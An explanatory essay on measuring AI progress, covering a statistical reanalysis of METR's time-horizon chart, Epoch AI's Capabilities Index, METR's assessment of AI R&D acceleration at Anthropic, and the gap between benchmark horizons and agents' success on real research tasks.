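METR's chart gives the step from 3 to 30 minutes the same height as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether the two steps are equally hard. It reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in October, using item-response theory. This statistical method, used in many school examinations, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together, based on which questions each pupil got right.

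Tasks that take people longer were steadily harder for AI over most of the range, but difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the AI time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, then predicted results on tasks they had left out when fitting it. Their predictions scored better than those of a simpler method from METR's research on all 12 of their measures. With only 79 families of related tasks, though, some of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. The main gains were for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where some of the new horizon estimates lay outside METR's 95 percent ranges. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the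 same estimates.

Some of the rise in the chart around 2024 may therefore exaggerate the change in ability, because leading models were crossing the flat region at the time. The 89-day doubling time is also less certain, since its line starts there. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. Their estimates do not use release dates, so the method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

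Nguyen and Fithian also ranked the systems by estimated ability, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, and matched them better than their own horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where it is a poor guide to hours of work. The hours matter for forecasts, because people extend the line to points such as "a month of human work". The available tasks go up to about 30 hours, and the present data can't show whether difficulty flattens again or rises steeply beyond that.

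### A second measure

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score without using human time. It uses a form of item-response theory, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126, o1 about 142 and GPT-5 about 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Using data to September 2026, it estimated that the score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore supports METR's finding of a speed-up in 2024 but shows no sign of a further speed-up or a slowdown since then.

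Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. At that rate, 14 or 15 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. The rule comes from the same models METR had measured, so its agreement with METR is weaker evidence than agreement from independent data would be. As with chess ratings, the shape of the trend also depends on the scale, since a steady climb on Epoch AI's index is exponential growth in METR's time horizon.

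AI progress seems to have sped up inside one company. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated an overall speed-up of about two times and thought most of it came from the use of AI in research. Many people had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

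Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

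If it holds, this would be the first measured sign that AI progress is substantially speeding itself up. But a growth rate that doubles once is compatible with faster exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth would require the rate to keep rising.

### From tests to real work

Naam mainly objects that test results are a poor guide to what AI does at work. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their AI agents complete real research tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that the agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests and Epoch AI's index are 33 and 41 times as long. METR had already warned that an expert who knows a project may work much faster than the people it timed. Naam puts that difference at up to tenfold, and a large gap remains after accounting for it.

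He also argues that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI is growing far more slowly than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task. Fitting those rates with METR's formula for the odds of success gives a rough estimate of how both horizons have changed.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
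| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated length for 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Calculated length for 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. The calculation extends the formula well below two hours, so the last row is only a rough guide, but it agrees with Naam's figure. On METR's tests, the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

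The difference probably comes from the mixture of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If agents improve quickly at some kinds of work but keep struggling with others, whatever the length of the task, they can complete many more long tasks and still fail at a good share of short ones. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate much higher than 50 percent.

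METR has since tried to bring its tests closer to such work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

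Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar weakness when their agents had to judge their own research. Exponential growth on checkable tasks would lead to an intelligence explosion much sooner if judgement improved along with it. METR has only begun to measure judgement in this way, so there is no trend to extrapolate yet.
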